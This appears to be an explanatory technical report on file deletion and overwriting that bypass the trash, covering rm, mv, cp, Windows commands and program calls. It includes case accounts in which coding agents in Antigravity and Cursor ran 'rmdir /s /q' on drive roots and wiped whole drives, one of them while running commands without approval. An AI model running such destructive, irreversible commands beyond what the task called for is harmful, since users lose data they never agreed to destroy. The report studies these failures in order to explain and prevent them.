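# File deletion and overwriting that bypass the trash folder

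## What the trash folder is and which deletions reach it

A trash folder holds deleted files so that the user can still recover them. When someone deletes a file in a graphical file manager, such as the Finder on a Mac or File Explorer on Windows, the file stays in this folder until the user restores it or a manual or automatic clean-up removes it for good. macOS and most Linux desktops call the folder the Trash, and Windows calls it the Recycle Bin. The original Macintosh had one, and the other desktop systems followed. Gruber (2003), who writes about Apple software, defended two-stage deletion by arguing that the time people lose to it is trivial compared with the time they lose when they erase something important by accident.

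The trash is a convention of desktop software, and the part of the operating system that stores files works without it. A program can delete, replace or empty a file without using the trash. This used to matter mainly to programmers and administrators, but it now also matters to anyone who lets an AI system work on their files, because such systems delete files mostly with typed commands.

### Names and contents

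A file consists of its contents and one or more names in directories (folders). Most files have a single name, but Linux and macOS let a user give the same contents a second name in another directory without storing them twice. Moving a file between directories on the same disk moves only its name, so a ten-gigabyte video moves as fast as a short text file.

The basic delete operation also works on names. On Linux, it is a request to the operating system called `unlink`, which removes one name, according to Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*. The system frees the file's space once no name is left and no running program has the file open. Trashing instead moves the file and records where it came from.

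### One file on its way to the trash

The trash mechanism is easiest to see on Linux, where its specification is public. GNOME and KDE, two of the main Linux desktops, once had separate trash mechanisms. Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014) wrote a common specification, first drafted in 2004, for freedesktop.org, a project that maintains shared conventions for such desktops. It lets one program list and restore files that another has trashed. They distinguish "trashing", which moves a file to the trash, from "erasing", which unlinks it and generally leaves nothing to recover.

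Suppose a user called Ana deletes `chapter 2.txt` from the folder `/home/ana/thesis`. Her trash is a directory, by default `.local/share/Trash` inside her home folder, with two subdirectories named `files` and `info`. The file manager first creates a small text file in `info`, called `chapter 2.txt.trashinfo`:

```
[Trash Info]
Path=/home/ana/thesis/chapter%202.txt
DeletionDate=2026-03-04T15:20:07
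```

The `%20` stands for the space in the file's name. The specification's sample record has a date without hyphens, which contradicts the format given in its text. The file manager moves the file into `files` only after writing the record. To restore the file, a program looks up the path in the record and moves the file back.

The file manager creates the record first so that two programs trashing files called `chapter 2.txt` at the same moment cannot both take the name. It asks the system to create the record only if no file of that name exists, so one of the programs has to choose another name. The same rule protects Ana's earlier file if she trashes a second `chapter 2.txt` next week. The new file gets a different name in `files` and a matching record, and the earlier one stays as it was. A program must therefore never work out a file's original name from its name in `files`. Only the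 record contains the original name, and Ramendik and colleagues class a missing record as an emergency to report to the user or the administrator.

A file on a USB stick is harder to trash, because moving it to Ana's home folder would mean copying all its contents. The specification allows a program to use a trash directory on the stick, make the slow copy, or not offer trashing there at all. If a user does something that normally trashes a file and the program won't trash it, the program must warn the user and must not erase the file without confirmation. These rules apply only to software that implements the trash, so a program that simply calls `unlink` doesn't violate them.

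Windows and macOS provide the same function but expose less of how it works. Tietze (2021), in *Trash File from Emacs with Put-Back Enabled on macOS*, set the text editor Emacs to move deleted files into the Mac's `.Trash` folder, but the Finder's "Put Back" command did not work on them. He compared them with files that the Finder had trashed, looking for a hidden attribute that would explain the difference, and found none. A plain move does not create whatever record macOS uses. The supported method is a separate request, Apple's *trashItem(at:resultingItemURL:)*, which moves the item, may rename it, and returns its new location to the program. On Windows, a program instead makes a more general delete request, with the Recycle Bin as an option.

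### A program has to ask

Windows programs send deleted files to the Recycle Bin only if the programmer turns that option on. Microsoft's *SHFileOperationW function (shellapi.h)* describes a call that can copy, move, rename or delete files, and it deletes them permanently unless the program sets a flag named `FOF_ALLOWUNDO`. Microsoft recommends a simpler call, `DeleteFile`, for programmers who want a guarantee that the file will not go to the Recycle Bin. The newer interface that replaced the first call has its own recycling flag, which Microsoft's *IFileOperation::SetOperationFlags method (shobjidl_core.h)* dates to Windows 8. Microsoft's *RecycleOption Enum*, which covers one of the company's programming libraries, lists two choices, permanent deletion and sending to the Recycle Bin, with permanent deletion as the default.

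A Mac programmer can delete a file or folder with either `trashItem`, which moves it to the Trash, or `removeItem`. According to Apple's documentation, `removeItem` removes the item immediately, along with everything inside if it is a folder. Linux's `unlink` has no option to move a file to the trash.

On all three systems, a file reaches the trash only if a program sends it there. A partial exception is the "preloaded libraries" that Ramendik and colleagues mention among the early Linux trash implementations. Once a user installs one of these between a program and the system, it turns the program's ordinary delete requests into moves to the trash.

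A program's request to move a file to the trash can also fail. In *Trash support*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer asked how to tell in advance whether a given disk supports the Trash. Apple engineer Kevin Elliott advised against trying, because security software can block an individual request for reasons no program can foresee, even if the previous request succeeded. He said the program should call `trashItem` and use a fallback if the call fails, which usually means asking the user and then deleting the file immediately. Elliott added that direct deletion is sometimes the better choice from the start, for instance when a user is deleting enormous files to free space. As an alternative, he pointed to the "Recently Deleted" album in Apple's Photos, which is a trash specific to that application. Such arrangements are generally called soft deletion, where the file disappears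 from view but its contents can be restored for a time.

### The shell and the coding agent

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and runs other programs. If a user types `rm notes.txt`, the shell runs the program `rm`, which removes the name `notes.txt`. No file manager is involved, so nothing moves the file to the trash. A shell command can use the trash if it is written to do so. Apple's manual page *TRASH(8)* (2023) describes a `trash` command, present since macOS 15.0, that moves files to the user's trash folder. But `rm` is decades older, and it is the command that scripts and tutorials use.

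A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running shell commands. When a user asks it to tidy up a project, the model writes a command, the software around it runs the command, and the model uses the output to write the next one. The agent's deletions therefore follow the shell's defaults. A file it deletes with `rm` does not go to the trash, even if the user is used to deleting files by dragging them there.

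### Bypass paths

In this report, a bypass path is any operation that destroys a file's contents or removes its last remaining name without first placing a copy in the trash. An operation counts as a bypass path even if the file survives in a backup. Emptying the trash is not a bypass path, because the file went there first.

Running `rm` on an ordinary file with one name removes that name and leaves no copy in the trash. If the file has a second name elsewhere, `rm` destroys nothing, because the contents remain reachable through that name. The definition therefore specifies the *last* name.

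Moving or renaming a file can also bypass the trash folder. If a folder already contains `report.txt`, the command `mv draft.txt report.txt` gives that name to the draft and removes it from the old report, without sending the old report to the trash. Programmers call this clobbering. It can happen even though the user hasn't asked to delete anything, because the command names `report.txt` only as the destination.

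A third command, `truncate -s 0 server.log`, cuts a file to zero length. It also bypasses the trash folder, because it removes the contents without saving a copy. The file stays in the directory listing with a size of zero. A definition that covered only deletion would miss this case, as would a safeguard that checked only for `rm`.

The hard case is replacing a file in a graphical file manager. A user drags a file into a folder that already holds one of the same name and clicks "Replace" when prompted. Whether the old file goes to the trash depends on the program, though one might expect it to, since file managers normally put deleted files there. The evidence varies in quality.

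Muniz (2024), in *Replacing a file with another file with the same name should cause...*, reported that KDE's file manager, Dolphin, permanently deletes a file when another with the same name replaces it, and asked that the replaced file go to the trash instead. The project's tracker listed the request as confirmed, and it was still open in August 2025, when Muniz added that merging two folders destroys same-named files in the same way.

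In *When 'replace'ing files/folders, they are deleted instead of trashed*, Lee (2005) reported the same behavior in GNOME's file manager, Nautilus. One commenter, Christian Kirbach, saw no bug, because the word "replace" already implies that the old data will go. Bryan Clark answered that people do not read the word that way and that a copy in the trash would please more users than it annoyed, though he saw no point in trashing a file identical to its replacement. In 2007 another user reported a worse outcome, in which Nautilus lacked the permissions to complete a replacement but removed the old file anyway, leaving him with neither version. GNOME closed the report in 2021 in a mass closure of old tickets, with no fix on record. GTK's *GioFileCopyFlags*, which lists copy options in the programming library beneath Nautilus, gives some indication of the present state. It includes one option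 to overwrite an existing file and another to back it up, but none to trash it.

The direct evidence for the Mac dates from 2003, when Gruber wrote that the Finder permanently erased a replaced item, and that Undo moved the replacement back to its original location without restoring the erased item. The Eclectic Light Company's *Has the Finder become badly behaved?* (2022) describes the dialog's choices, which by then included keeping both files, but not what happens to a replaced file. Gruber's account may or may not describe a current Mac.

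Accounts from users and volunteers, rather than Microsoft's documentation, suggest that Windows does not send overwritten files to the Recycle Bin. In Microsoft Support Community's *Undo moves in windows 11* (2023), a volunteer moderator told someone who had moved many files over existing ones that undo would reverse the move but not the overwriting. He suggested looking for backup copies and did not mention the Recycle Bin. In the days of Windows 7, Michael REMY's *Trash is not used in replace case, bug or windows feature ?* raised the issue on the forum of Total Commander, a third-party file manager, and another user replied that Windows 95 had already worked this way. A customer of a rival product made the same complaint in Directory Opus' *Move overwritten files to the Recycle Bin*.

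"Replace" therefore bypasses the trash in Dolphin, very probably does so in Windows, and did so in the Finder and Nautilus when people last described them closely. Programs can avoid this. WinSCP, which transfers files between computers, has a setting that moves overwritten remote files to a recycle bin. WinSCP's *It was not possible to overwrite remote file, when moving of overwritten...* describes a fault in that feature, since fixed. When WinSCP could not move the old file to the bin, it did not overwrite it, so the old file was not lost.

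Gruber had proposed the same remedy for the Finder. He guessed that Apple had never adopted it because the first Macintosh ran from floppy disks, which often had no room for both the old file and the new one. That reason no longer applies, but Muniz noted a smaller problem in his own request. Once the old file is in the trash, the new file occupies its original location, so restoring the old file means swapping the two instead of just moving one back.

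### False reversibility

An undo command that reverses a move without restoring the file it overwrote can lead to false reversibility, the mistake of treating a permanent action as one that can be undone. For example, a person might click "Replace" believing that Ctrl-Z will bring the old file back. The trash encourages this belief because, as Ramendik and colleagues observed, desktop users do not expect a deleted file to be permanently gone.

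Other mistakes also destroy files permanently. Gruber (2005) described how Matt Mullenweg, who had recently switched from Windows, lost a folder of photographs on his Mac. When a user chose to replace one folder with another, Windows merged the two, while the Finder deleted the old one. Mullenweg expected a merge, so his mistake was about what the action would do, not whether he could undo it. Someone else may know exactly what a command does, and that it is permanent, but run it on the wrong folder. When a coding agent destroys a file, any of these mistakes could be the cause, and the command looks the same in each case.

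What a developer should change depends on which explanation is right. One option is to change post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text, when its developer shapes its behaviour with examples and rewards. Examples could show a model checking whether a destination exists before moving a file there, or using `trash` instead of `rm`. But rewards could discourage these habits if the model is rewarded for finishing a task and nobody checks what else it destroyed, because the precautions would add steps without increasing the reward.

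## Direct deletion by shell commands and program calls

When a person or coding agent deletes a file with `rm`, the file's name disappears from the folder immediately, but its contents can stay on the disk much longer. How much the user can recover depends on what happens in the meantime.

### How `rm` removes a file

`rm` has the operating system unlink each file the user lists. For each file, the system keeps a link count, the number of names the file has. Each unlink lowers this count by one, according to *unlink(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, part of the standard for Unix-like systems.

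Suppose Ana keeps her references in `refs.db`. The same file has a second name, `refs-2025.db`, and her reference manager has it open.

1. Ana runs `rm refs.db`. The link count falls from two to one, and she can still open the file under its other name.
2. She runs `rm refs-2025.db`. The count falls to zero, and no folder lists the file any more. The reference manager can still read it and write to it, because it already has the file open.
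3. She closes the reference manager. The system marks the space as free, and new files can overwrite it.

A short program by Kerrisk (2026), *t_unlink.c*, shows that a deleted file keeps taking up disk space while a program still has it open. Deleting a running server's large log may therefore free no space until the server closes it. Programmers sometimes use this behavior deliberately. For example, rsync, a tool for copying files between folders or computers, sometimes deletes a temporary file while still using it so that the file no longer appears in its folder.

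Parts of a deleted file may remain in free space until something overwrites them. GNU, the project whose basic commands most Linux systems have long used, gives two estimates of the odds of recovery. GNU's *rm*, the online manual, says recovery is usually possible. GNU's *rm(1)*, from the April 2026 release, says only that someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents. Both passages are for people who want a file permanently gone, and they recommend the program `shred`. For anyone who wants a file back, the more cautious wording is the safer guide.

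Making a file read-only does not protect it from deletion. Unlinking a file requires write permission on its folder, as the Linux man-pages explain, because it changes the folder's list of names. As a partial safeguard, `rm` prompts for confirmation before deleting a file that the user can't write to. This is its only default prompt, and it appears only if the user has not given `-f` and `rm` is reading its input from a terminal. Software that runs commands for a coding agent often attaches no terminal, in which case `rm` deletes the read-only file without prompting.

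### Commands that delete more than they name

By default, `rm` does not remove folders. With `-r`, it deletes the files in a folder and all its subfolders, then removes the emptied folders. A command such as `rm -r build` doesn't show how many files it will delete, and it lists them as it deletes them only if the user adds `-v`. The `-f` option suppresses all prompts and ignores missing files, so a mistyped name produces no error. It also cancels an earlier `-i`, the option that makes `rm` prompt before deleting each file.

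GNU's version of `rm` will not recursively remove `/`, the top folder of the whole system, unless the user adds an option to override this. It has no such rule for a user's home folder, and GNU describes one way to delete it by accident. Programmers sometimes build software inside a disposable folder that imitates a complete system, and attach their real `/home` folder inside it for convenience. If they forget to detach it, running `rm -rf` on the disposable folder also deletes everything in `/home`. The option `--one-file-system` makes `rm` skip folders on a different file system, but it doesn't help if `/home` and the disposable folder are on the same one. Ubuntu's *rm*, which documents a non-GNU version of the command, lists this option as not implemented.

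The order of the words in a `find` command can determine how much it deletes. `find` searches a folder and everything below it, applying the parts of the command to each file from left to right, and its `-delete` action removes files. The command `find project -name "*.tmp" -delete` tests the name first and deletes only the matches. If `-delete` comes before the name test, as in `find project -delete -name "*.tmp"`, `find` tries to delete everything in `project`. GNU gives a command of this kind as an example of one that almost certainly doesn't do what its author intended.

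A trial run can catch the mistake. GNU suggests running the command with `-print`, which only lists files, before switching to `-delete`. The two can behave differently because `-delete` makes `find` process a folder's contents before the folder itself, which disables `-prune`, the option for leaving a folder out of the search. GNU therefore advises adding `-depth` to the trial so that it processes files in the same order as the real run.

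rsync can delete files that the user has not described at all. With `--delete`, it removes any file in the destination that the source doesn't have, so that the destination becomes an exact copy. Suppose Ana backs up her photographs this way from an external disk. One day the disk isn't connected, and its usual location is just an empty folder. rsync finds no photographs in the source and deletes the ones in the backup. It has a safeguard that stops deletions when it hits an error reading the source, but reading an empty folder causes no error.

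The rsync manual warns that the `--delete` option can be dangerous and recommends trying it first with `--dry-run`, which shows what rsync would delete. Users can also limit the number of deletions with `--max-delete`. Once rsync reaches that limit, it skips the remaining deletions and reports how many it skipped, but it does not restore files it has already deleted.

### Deletion commands on Windows

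Windows has two shells in common use, the older Command Prompt and PowerShell. In the Command Prompt, `del` deletes files and `rmdir` (or `rd`) deletes folders. Microsoft's documentation page *del* warns that users can't retrieve a file they delete this way. Recovery software sometimes can, but `del` itself has no way to restore files. If the user gives `del` the name of a folder, it deletes all the files in that folder. With `/s`, it also deletes matching files in every subfolder. It prompts "Are you sure (Y/N)?" before deleting everything in a folder with `*.*`, and `/q` turns this prompt off.

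Safari Books Online's *del or erase* describes the Windows `del` command as deleting files without sending them to the Recycle Bin, and Computer Hope's *Del command* says the same of deletion from the Windows command line generally. Microsoft's page for `del` doesn't mention the Recycle Bin.

`rmdir` on its own removes only an empty folder. With `/s`, it asks for confirmation, then deletes the folder and everything inside. Adding `/q` skips the confirmation.

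PowerShell's deletion command is `Remove-Item`. Its aliases include `rm`, `del`, `rd` and `rmdir`, but its options differ from those of the original commands. In *PowerShell for `rm -rf`*, jessitron (2020) found that `rm -rf foo` only produced an error, because `Remove-Item` has no `-rf` option. When she typed `rm foo` instead, PowerShell displayed the folder's full path, a warning that it had contents, and a prompt to confirm the deletion.

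PowerShell's `Remove-Item` command prompts for confirmation whenever someone tries to delete a non-empty folder without `-Recurse`. According to Microsoft's *Remove-Item*, the setting that normally turns off confirmation does not suppress this prompt, but adding `-Recurse` does. The `-Force` option serves a different purpose from `-f` in `rm`. It lets the command delete hidden and read-only files.

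`Remove-Item` can also delete files that the user meant to keep. Its `-Exclude` option takes a pattern for files to keep, but with `-Recurse` the pattern applies only to the current folder. For example, excluding `*.docx` keeps the Word documents at the top level but deletes everything in the subfolders, including Word documents. Adding `-WhatIf` shows what the command would do without running it. None of the options Microsoft lists sends anything to the Recycle Bin.

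### Deletion from inside a program

A script can delete files without using any of these commands. In Python, `os.remove`, `os.unlink` and `Path.unlink` each delete a single file, as Linuxize's *Delete Files and Directories in Python* explains. `shutil.rmtree` deletes a folder and its contents. An early edition of Python's *shutil* lists `os.remove` and `os.rmdir` as the two functions that can fail during this process, which indicates that `rmtree` calls them repeatedly, much as `rm -r` unlinks one file after another.

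Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, has a similar pair of functions. `fs.unlink` removes one file, and `fs.rm` can remove a whole folder when its `recursive` option is on. To send files to the trash in either language, a programmer has to add a separate package or call the operating system's own trash function.

These functions have no confirmation prompt. The deletion may also be harder for a person supervising an agent to notice. If the agent asks to run `python cleanup.py`, the command doesn't mention deletion, and the supervisor has to read the script to learn that it calls `rmtree`.

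### A prompt doesn't mean there is a trash folder

People often confuse the confirmation prompt with the trash, perhaps because both protect against accidental deletion. A prompt comes before the deletion and gives the user a chance to stop it. The trash helps afterwards, when the user has changed their mind or discovered a mistake. Software can have either one without the other:

| | The file goes to the trash | The file does not go to the trash |
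|---|---|---|
| **The software asks first** | A file manager set to confirm every deletion | `rm -i`, `rmdir /s` |
| **The software doesn't ask** | Dragging a file to the Mac's Trash | `rm -f`, `rmdir /s /q` |

Turning off the prompt moves a command from the top row to the bottom one, but it stays in the same column.

### The Antigravity drive deletions

In late 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece lost the contents of his D: drive while using Antigravity, Google's software for programming with AI agents. He described the loss on Reddit and in a video, and The Register interviewed him as "Tassos M" for *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He had wanted a program that would sort his photographs by rating. While working on it, the agent tried to clear the project's cache of temporary files, but ran the deletion on the drive's top folder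 instead. Tassos was using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without waiting for approval.

How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. It reports that the user lost everything on the drive and that recovery software could not salvage most of the media files. The Register adds that he had most of the data backed up on another drive. These details come from the user and what the agent told him. Google told The Register that it was investigating but did not confirm the cause.

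How-To Geek wrote that `/q` stops the system from asking for confirmation and "bypasses the Recycle Bin entirely". TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* also linked the flag to the lack of any file recovery. The Register reported that the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin but did not blame the flag. The explanation about the flag may have come from the agent, since How-To Geek drew on the agent's review of its own logs, but none of the three articles quotes the agent on this point.

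Only the part about confirmation is right. According to Microsoft, `/q` only suppresses the confirmation prompt that `rmdir /s` would otherwise show. Microsoft's page advises people to move or back up important files before using the flag, and doesn't mention the Recycle Bin. That omission is weak evidence by itself, but Windows programs have to request recycling, as the previous section explained, and Computer Hope also says that command-line deletions skip the bin. Without `/q`, the command would have asked for confirmation, but answering yes would have deleted the files just as permanently.

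The `/q` flag may still have contributed to the accident by suppressing the confirmation prompt. A prompt about `d:\` could have alerted Tassos to the wrong target in time to prevent the deletion, provided that it reached him and the agent did not simply answer it. Someone who believed the press explanation might drop `/q` and wrongly expect to find the deleted files in the Recycle Bin.

In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, a second Antigravity user reported losing most of a C: drive in July 2026. The user had told the agent to stop a download job, delete the working folders from that session and start again. An apology reproduced in the thread, apparently the agent's, gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`. Microsoft's page for `rd` explains that a leading backslash in a Windows path means the top folder of the drive, whichever folder the user is in, so a backslash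 alone refers to the entire drive.

This apology gave a better reason for the empty Recycle Bin, which was that the command prompt had deleted the files directly. The rest of the thread is less consistent. The user first wrote that the agent ran the command without asking for confirmation, but later described a tool that asked so often that approving became a habit, so it is unclear whether it asked before running this command. The user also first described decades of files as unrecoverable, but later reported recovering most of the work from cloud copies.

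### The Cursor `rmdir` case

A report from a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, contains more technical detail. The forum post, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, describes an incident in June 2026. The user asked the agent to move a project folder from the Desktop to the D: drive, with auto-run on so that commands could run without approval. The move succeeded. The agent then tried to delete the empty folder left on the Desktop, using a command of this form (names replaced):

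```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\ana\Desktop\project\""
```

The path is correct, but its quotation marks are nested inside another pair. The backslashes before the inner marks are supposed to show that those marks are part of the text and don't end it. Instead, according to the user, the command resolved to `C:\` and began deleting the whole drive. It produced about 95 kilobytes of output, with repeated "access denied" messages for files that Windows would not let it delete.

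The user blamed the way the Command Prompt strips quotation marks. The paths in the output begin with a backslash and have no drive letter, which suggests that the command broke off at the first inner quotation mark, leaving `rmdir /s /q \`, the same command as in the second Antigravity case. PowerShell would end the text there, since a backslash doesn't make it ignore the next quotation mark. The agent had also joined a second command to the first with a semicolon, which is how PowerShell separates commands. A Cursor staff member replied that the report matched a known problem with nested quotation marks on Windows, but did not say that anyone had checked the user's log. How-To Geek's version of the first Antigravity command includes `d:\`, so that accident may have had a different cause.

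One step before the `rmdir` command, the agent had deleted a single file with Cursor's `delete_file` tool. The log lists that deletion as accepted by the user but contains no decision about the `rmdir` command. The user concluded that Cursor had an approval step for deleting one file but none for deleting a whole tree of folders. That is a reasonable reading, but the log isn't enough to confirm it. With auto-run on, Cursor might have entered "accepted" by itself, and it might not record decisions about shell commands at all. The staff member did confirm that Cursor's separate list of files deleted by the agent leaves out anything deleted through the shell.

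Asking the user to approve the command might not have prevented the loss. The request would have displayed the correct path and the agent's description, "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". The user would have had to notice the faulty quotation marks to know to refuse it. A prompt from `rmdir`, which `/q` had turned off, would have been more likely to expose the problem because it would have appeared after the shell had resolved the actual target.

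The agent's own check also could not reveal how much had been deleted. Its second command was a line of Python that tested whether the Desktop folder still existed, and the answer would have been no whether `rmdir` had removed only that folder or most of the drive. The agent recognized the error in its next reasoning text, where it stated that a quotation problem had made `rmdir` delete the root of C: by mistake.

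This account comes from one user, who pieced it together after reinstalling Windows by using another AI model, GLM-5.2, to analyze Cursor data saved beforehand. The user reports that free space on the drive fell from about 400 to 200 gigabytes, but a mass deletion should have increased it. The user may have meant used space.

If the account is right, the agent got the target wrong. It was trying to remove a folder it thought was empty, so it had little reason to consider whether the deletion could be undone. The staff member recommended having Cursor ask before every command and also mentioned its File-Deletion Protection setting. At the time, that setting mainly caught `rm` and offered little protection against `rmdir`. A participant in the thread objected that people who are constantly asked for approval soon give it by reflex. The staff member agreed that it would be better to ask only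 about destructive commands, especially those aimed at a home folder or the top of a drive.

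## Moving and copying onto an existing file

In the Cursor case, the move succeeded and the deletion that followed caused the damage. A move can also destroy files by itself. If a file with the destination name already exists, `mv` and `cp` overwrite it, usually without a prompt by default.

### How `mv` replaces a file

Within one file system, `mv` makes a single request to the operating system, called `rename`, which replaces the file's old name with the new one. If another file already has the new name, the system replaces that file. Linux man-pages' *rename(2)* describes the replacement as atomic, which means that other programs never find the name missing. If the request fails, the existing file stays in place.

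When `mv` replaces a file, that file loses its name just as it would under `rm`. Suppose Ana's `report.txt` has a second name, `report-march.txt`, and she runs `mv draft.txt report.txt`. Afterward, `report.txt` refers to the draft, but the old report remains intact under `report-march.txt`.

Making the report read-only would not have stopped this, because `rename`, like `unlink`, depends on permission to change the folder. By default, `mv` prompts about read-only files under the same conditions as `rm`, so a coding agent that runs `mv` without a terminal gets no prompt.

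Folders are safer than files because, according to GNU's *mv*, the command replaces a destination folder only if that folder is empty. Otherwise, it reports an error and skips it. Unlike *mv*, the Finder used to replace full folders, which is how Mullenweg lost his photographs.

### Moves between file systems

`rename` cannot move a file to a different file system, such as one on a USB stick. When it fails for this reason, `mv` removes any existing file at the destination, copies the source there, and then removes the source. The Open Group's *mv*, part of the POSIX standard, specifies this order. OpenBSD documents the same sequence as an `rm`, a `cp` and another `rm`, each of which runs only if the previous one succeeded.

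If the stick fills up during the copy, the old file on it is already gone. GNU's `mv` also removes the partial copy, so Ana would still have her draft in its original folder but no version of the report on the stick. The standard guarantees that an interrupted move leaves a complete copy of the file being moved, at the source or the destination, but makes no such guarantee for the file being replaced. GNU's `--no-copy` option makes `mv` stop with an error instead of copying when it can't rename the file.

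### How `cp` overwrites a file

`cp` keeps the existing file and replaces its contents. It opens the target for writing, cuts it to zero length and writes the new contents, according to Arch Linux's copy of the 2017 POSIX standard. According to The Open Group's *open, openat*, the owner and permissions stay the same.

`cp` writes into the existing file, so the change appears under all of that file's names. If Ana runs `cp draft.txt report.txt`, both `report.txt` and `report-march.txt` contain the draft, and the old report is gone. The second name, `report-march.txt`, would have saved the report from `rm` or `mv`, but not from `cp`. If the copy stops partway, the target contains only part of the draft, but `draft.txt` is unharmed.

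`cp` can also overwrite a file in a folder that isn't named in the command. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file by its path. If the destination `report.txt` is a link to a file in Ana's archive, `cp` follows the link and overwrites the archived file, according to GNU's *cp*. `mv` would replace only the link.

A read-only target stops `cp`, which fails because it can't open the file for writing. The `--force` option removes this protection by having `cp` delete the target and try again. The `--remove-destination` option deletes every existing target before copying. For a file with two names, this is safer than overwriting it, because the old contents survive under the other name.

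### How `mv` reads its last argument

The effect of `mv ch1.txt archive` depends on what `archive` is when the command runs:

| `archive` is | One file to move | Several files to move |
|---|---|---|
| An existing folder | The file goes into the folder under its own name | All the files go into the folder |
| An existing file | The moved file replaces it | Error, and nothing moves |
| A name that does not exist | The file is renamed `archive` | Error, and nothing moves |

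A symbolic link to a folder counts as a folder. Moving or copying `ch1.txt` into an existing folder would replace any `ch1.txt` already there.

Wildcards make the outcome harder to predict. The shell replaces `*.txt` with the list of matching names before `mv` starts. If someone types `mv *.txt` without a destination and the folder has exactly two matching files, `mv` treats the second name as the destination and replaces the second file with the first. With three matching files, the same mistake produces an error, unless the last name belongs to a folder.

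### Three files and a missing folder

Ana wants to put `ch1.txt`, `ch2.txt` and `ch3.txt` in a folder called `archive`, which she has forgotten to create. She types:

```
mv ch1.txt ch2.txt ch3.txt archive
```

Under POSIX, an `mv` command with several sources needs an existing folder as its last argument. Otherwise, `mv` reports an error and leaves the files where they are. An early GNU manual page for `cp`, preserved by DiscMaster, describes the same rule for copying.

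Now suppose that she, or a coding agent working for her, moves the files one at a time:

```
mv ch1.txt archive
mv ch2.txt archive
mv ch3.txt archive
```

1. No folder called `archive` exists, so the first command renames `ch1.txt` to `archive`.
2. `archive` is now an ordinary file. The second command replaces it with `ch2.txt`, and the first chapter is lost.
3. The third command replaces it again, and the second chapter is lost.

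Ana is left with one file, named `archive`, that contains the third chapter. All three commands report success. A loop that runs `mv` once for each file also leaves only the last one, however many there are.

In general, moving *n* files this way loses *n* − 1 of them. The first move creates the file `archive`, and each later move overwrites the previous file, so only the last one survives. This assumes that none of the files has a second name and that no option protects them. If `archive` was already an ordinary file before the loop began, its contents are lost too.

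A loop of `cp` commands is less harmful at first because the three originals remain, though `archive` still ends up with only the third chapter. If Ana later deletes the originals, believing she has copies, she loses the first two chapters.

A wildcard can also cause `mv` to overwrite a file, depending on how many files match. If there is no directory named `archive`, `mv ch*.txt archive` produces an error when three files match, but when only one does, `mv` renames it to `archive`. Running the same command after writing another chapter would then overwrite the first chapter with the new one.

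A missing destination folder is also central to the Gemini CLI incident of July 2025. The next section covers the incident, along with tests of wildcard moves on Windows.

### The same moves on Windows

The Command Prompt's `move` is safer than `mv` when typed by hand. According to Microsoft's documentation, it prompts before overwriting by default, except in a batch script (a file of Command Prompt commands). The `/y` option turns the prompt off and `/-y` turns it on. The `COPYCMD` setting can apply `/y` in advance, so a user may get no prompt even when the command doesn't include `/y`.

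If Ana typed her three separate moves at the Command Prompt, the second would therefore need her confirmation before overwriting `archive`. In a batch script, the same lines would leave her with one chapter, as on Linux. Microsoft does not explain which rule applies when another program, such as a coding agent's software, passes a single command to the Command Prompt. This matters because agents often run commands this way.

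PowerShell's `Move-Item` command, which moves files, stops with an error if the target file already exists and overwrites it only if the user adds `-Force`. Microsoft's *Move-Item* gives an example much like Ana's, in which someone moves a series of text files to a folder that doesn't exist. The first file is renamed to the folder's intended name, and the next move fails because that name is in use. One file ends up with a misleading name, but all the files keep their contents.

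The error protects the files only if the person who sees it works out the cause. Someone might respond by adding `-Force`, which does not create the missing folder but does permit overwriting. Each later file would then replace the one before it, and *n* − 1 files would be lost. A trial run with `-WhatIf` is a better response.

On Windows, PowerShell also accepts `mv` and `move` as aliases for `Move-Item`. If `archive` is an existing file, `mv ch2.txt archive` gives an error in PowerShell but overwrites `archive` on Linux. Similarly, `move ch2.txt archive` gives an error in PowerShell but asks for confirmation in Command Prompt.

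### Why clobbering is harder to notice than deletion

Accidentally overwriting a file can be harder to notice than deleting it. A deleted file's name disappears from the folder, and the next program that needs the file fails with an error, which helps the user find the problem. When a move or copy overwrites a file, the name remains and programs can still open it, but they get the new file's contents. If the new file is an earlier draft of the same document, even a person who opens it may not realize for some time that anything is wrong.

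The details in a folder listing don't help much either. A moved file keeps its own modification date, so a replaced report may appear older than it did the day before. The size usually changes, but few people remember the sizes of their files.

In the missing-folder example, Ana or her agent could easily miss the mistake with a quick check. Testing whether `archive` exists would succeed. Running `ls archive` would also succeed and print `archive`, because `ls` prints the name of a file when it is given one instead of a folder. To detect the mistake, they would have to test whether `archive` is a folder, or compare the number of files in it with the number Ana started with.

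Moving the file back with `mv archive ch3.txt` restores the third chapter's name and location, but it can't recover the other two chapters, which were overwritten. People are likely to assume that a move is always reversible, because moving the file back fully undoes it when the destination didn't already exist.

### Safeguards against a missing folder

The simplest precaution is to end the destination with a slash, as in `mv ch1.txt archive/`. The slash marks `archive` as a folder, and POSIX requires `mv` to treat the command as an error if that folder doesn't exist. In the loop, every move would fail and all three chapters would stay in place.

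GNU's `-t` option has a similar effect. `mv -t archive ch1.txt` specifies `archive` as the destination folder, so `mv` will not use it as a new file name. `-t` isn't part of POSIX, so it may not work in scripts that must run on other systems. With either precaution, a moved file can still replace one of the same name already in the folder.

The similar-looking `-T` option does the reverse, making `mv` treat the last argument as an ordinary file name even if a folder has that name. This is useful when a script must never put a file inside a folder by accident, but it would not help Ana, because her three commands would still destroy the same two chapters.

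### Prompts and no-clobber options

The `-i` option makes `mv` or `cp` prompt before overwriting an existing file. This works well for a person at a keyboard. When software runs the command, the result depends on what is connected to its input, because POSIX has `mv -i` read the answer from there even if it isn't a terminal. If the input is empty, `mv` leaves the file alone. If the input stays open but nobody replies, the command waits. If a script automatically answers "yes", the file is overwritten. A later `-f` in the same command cancels `-i` for `mv`, but not for GNU `cp`.

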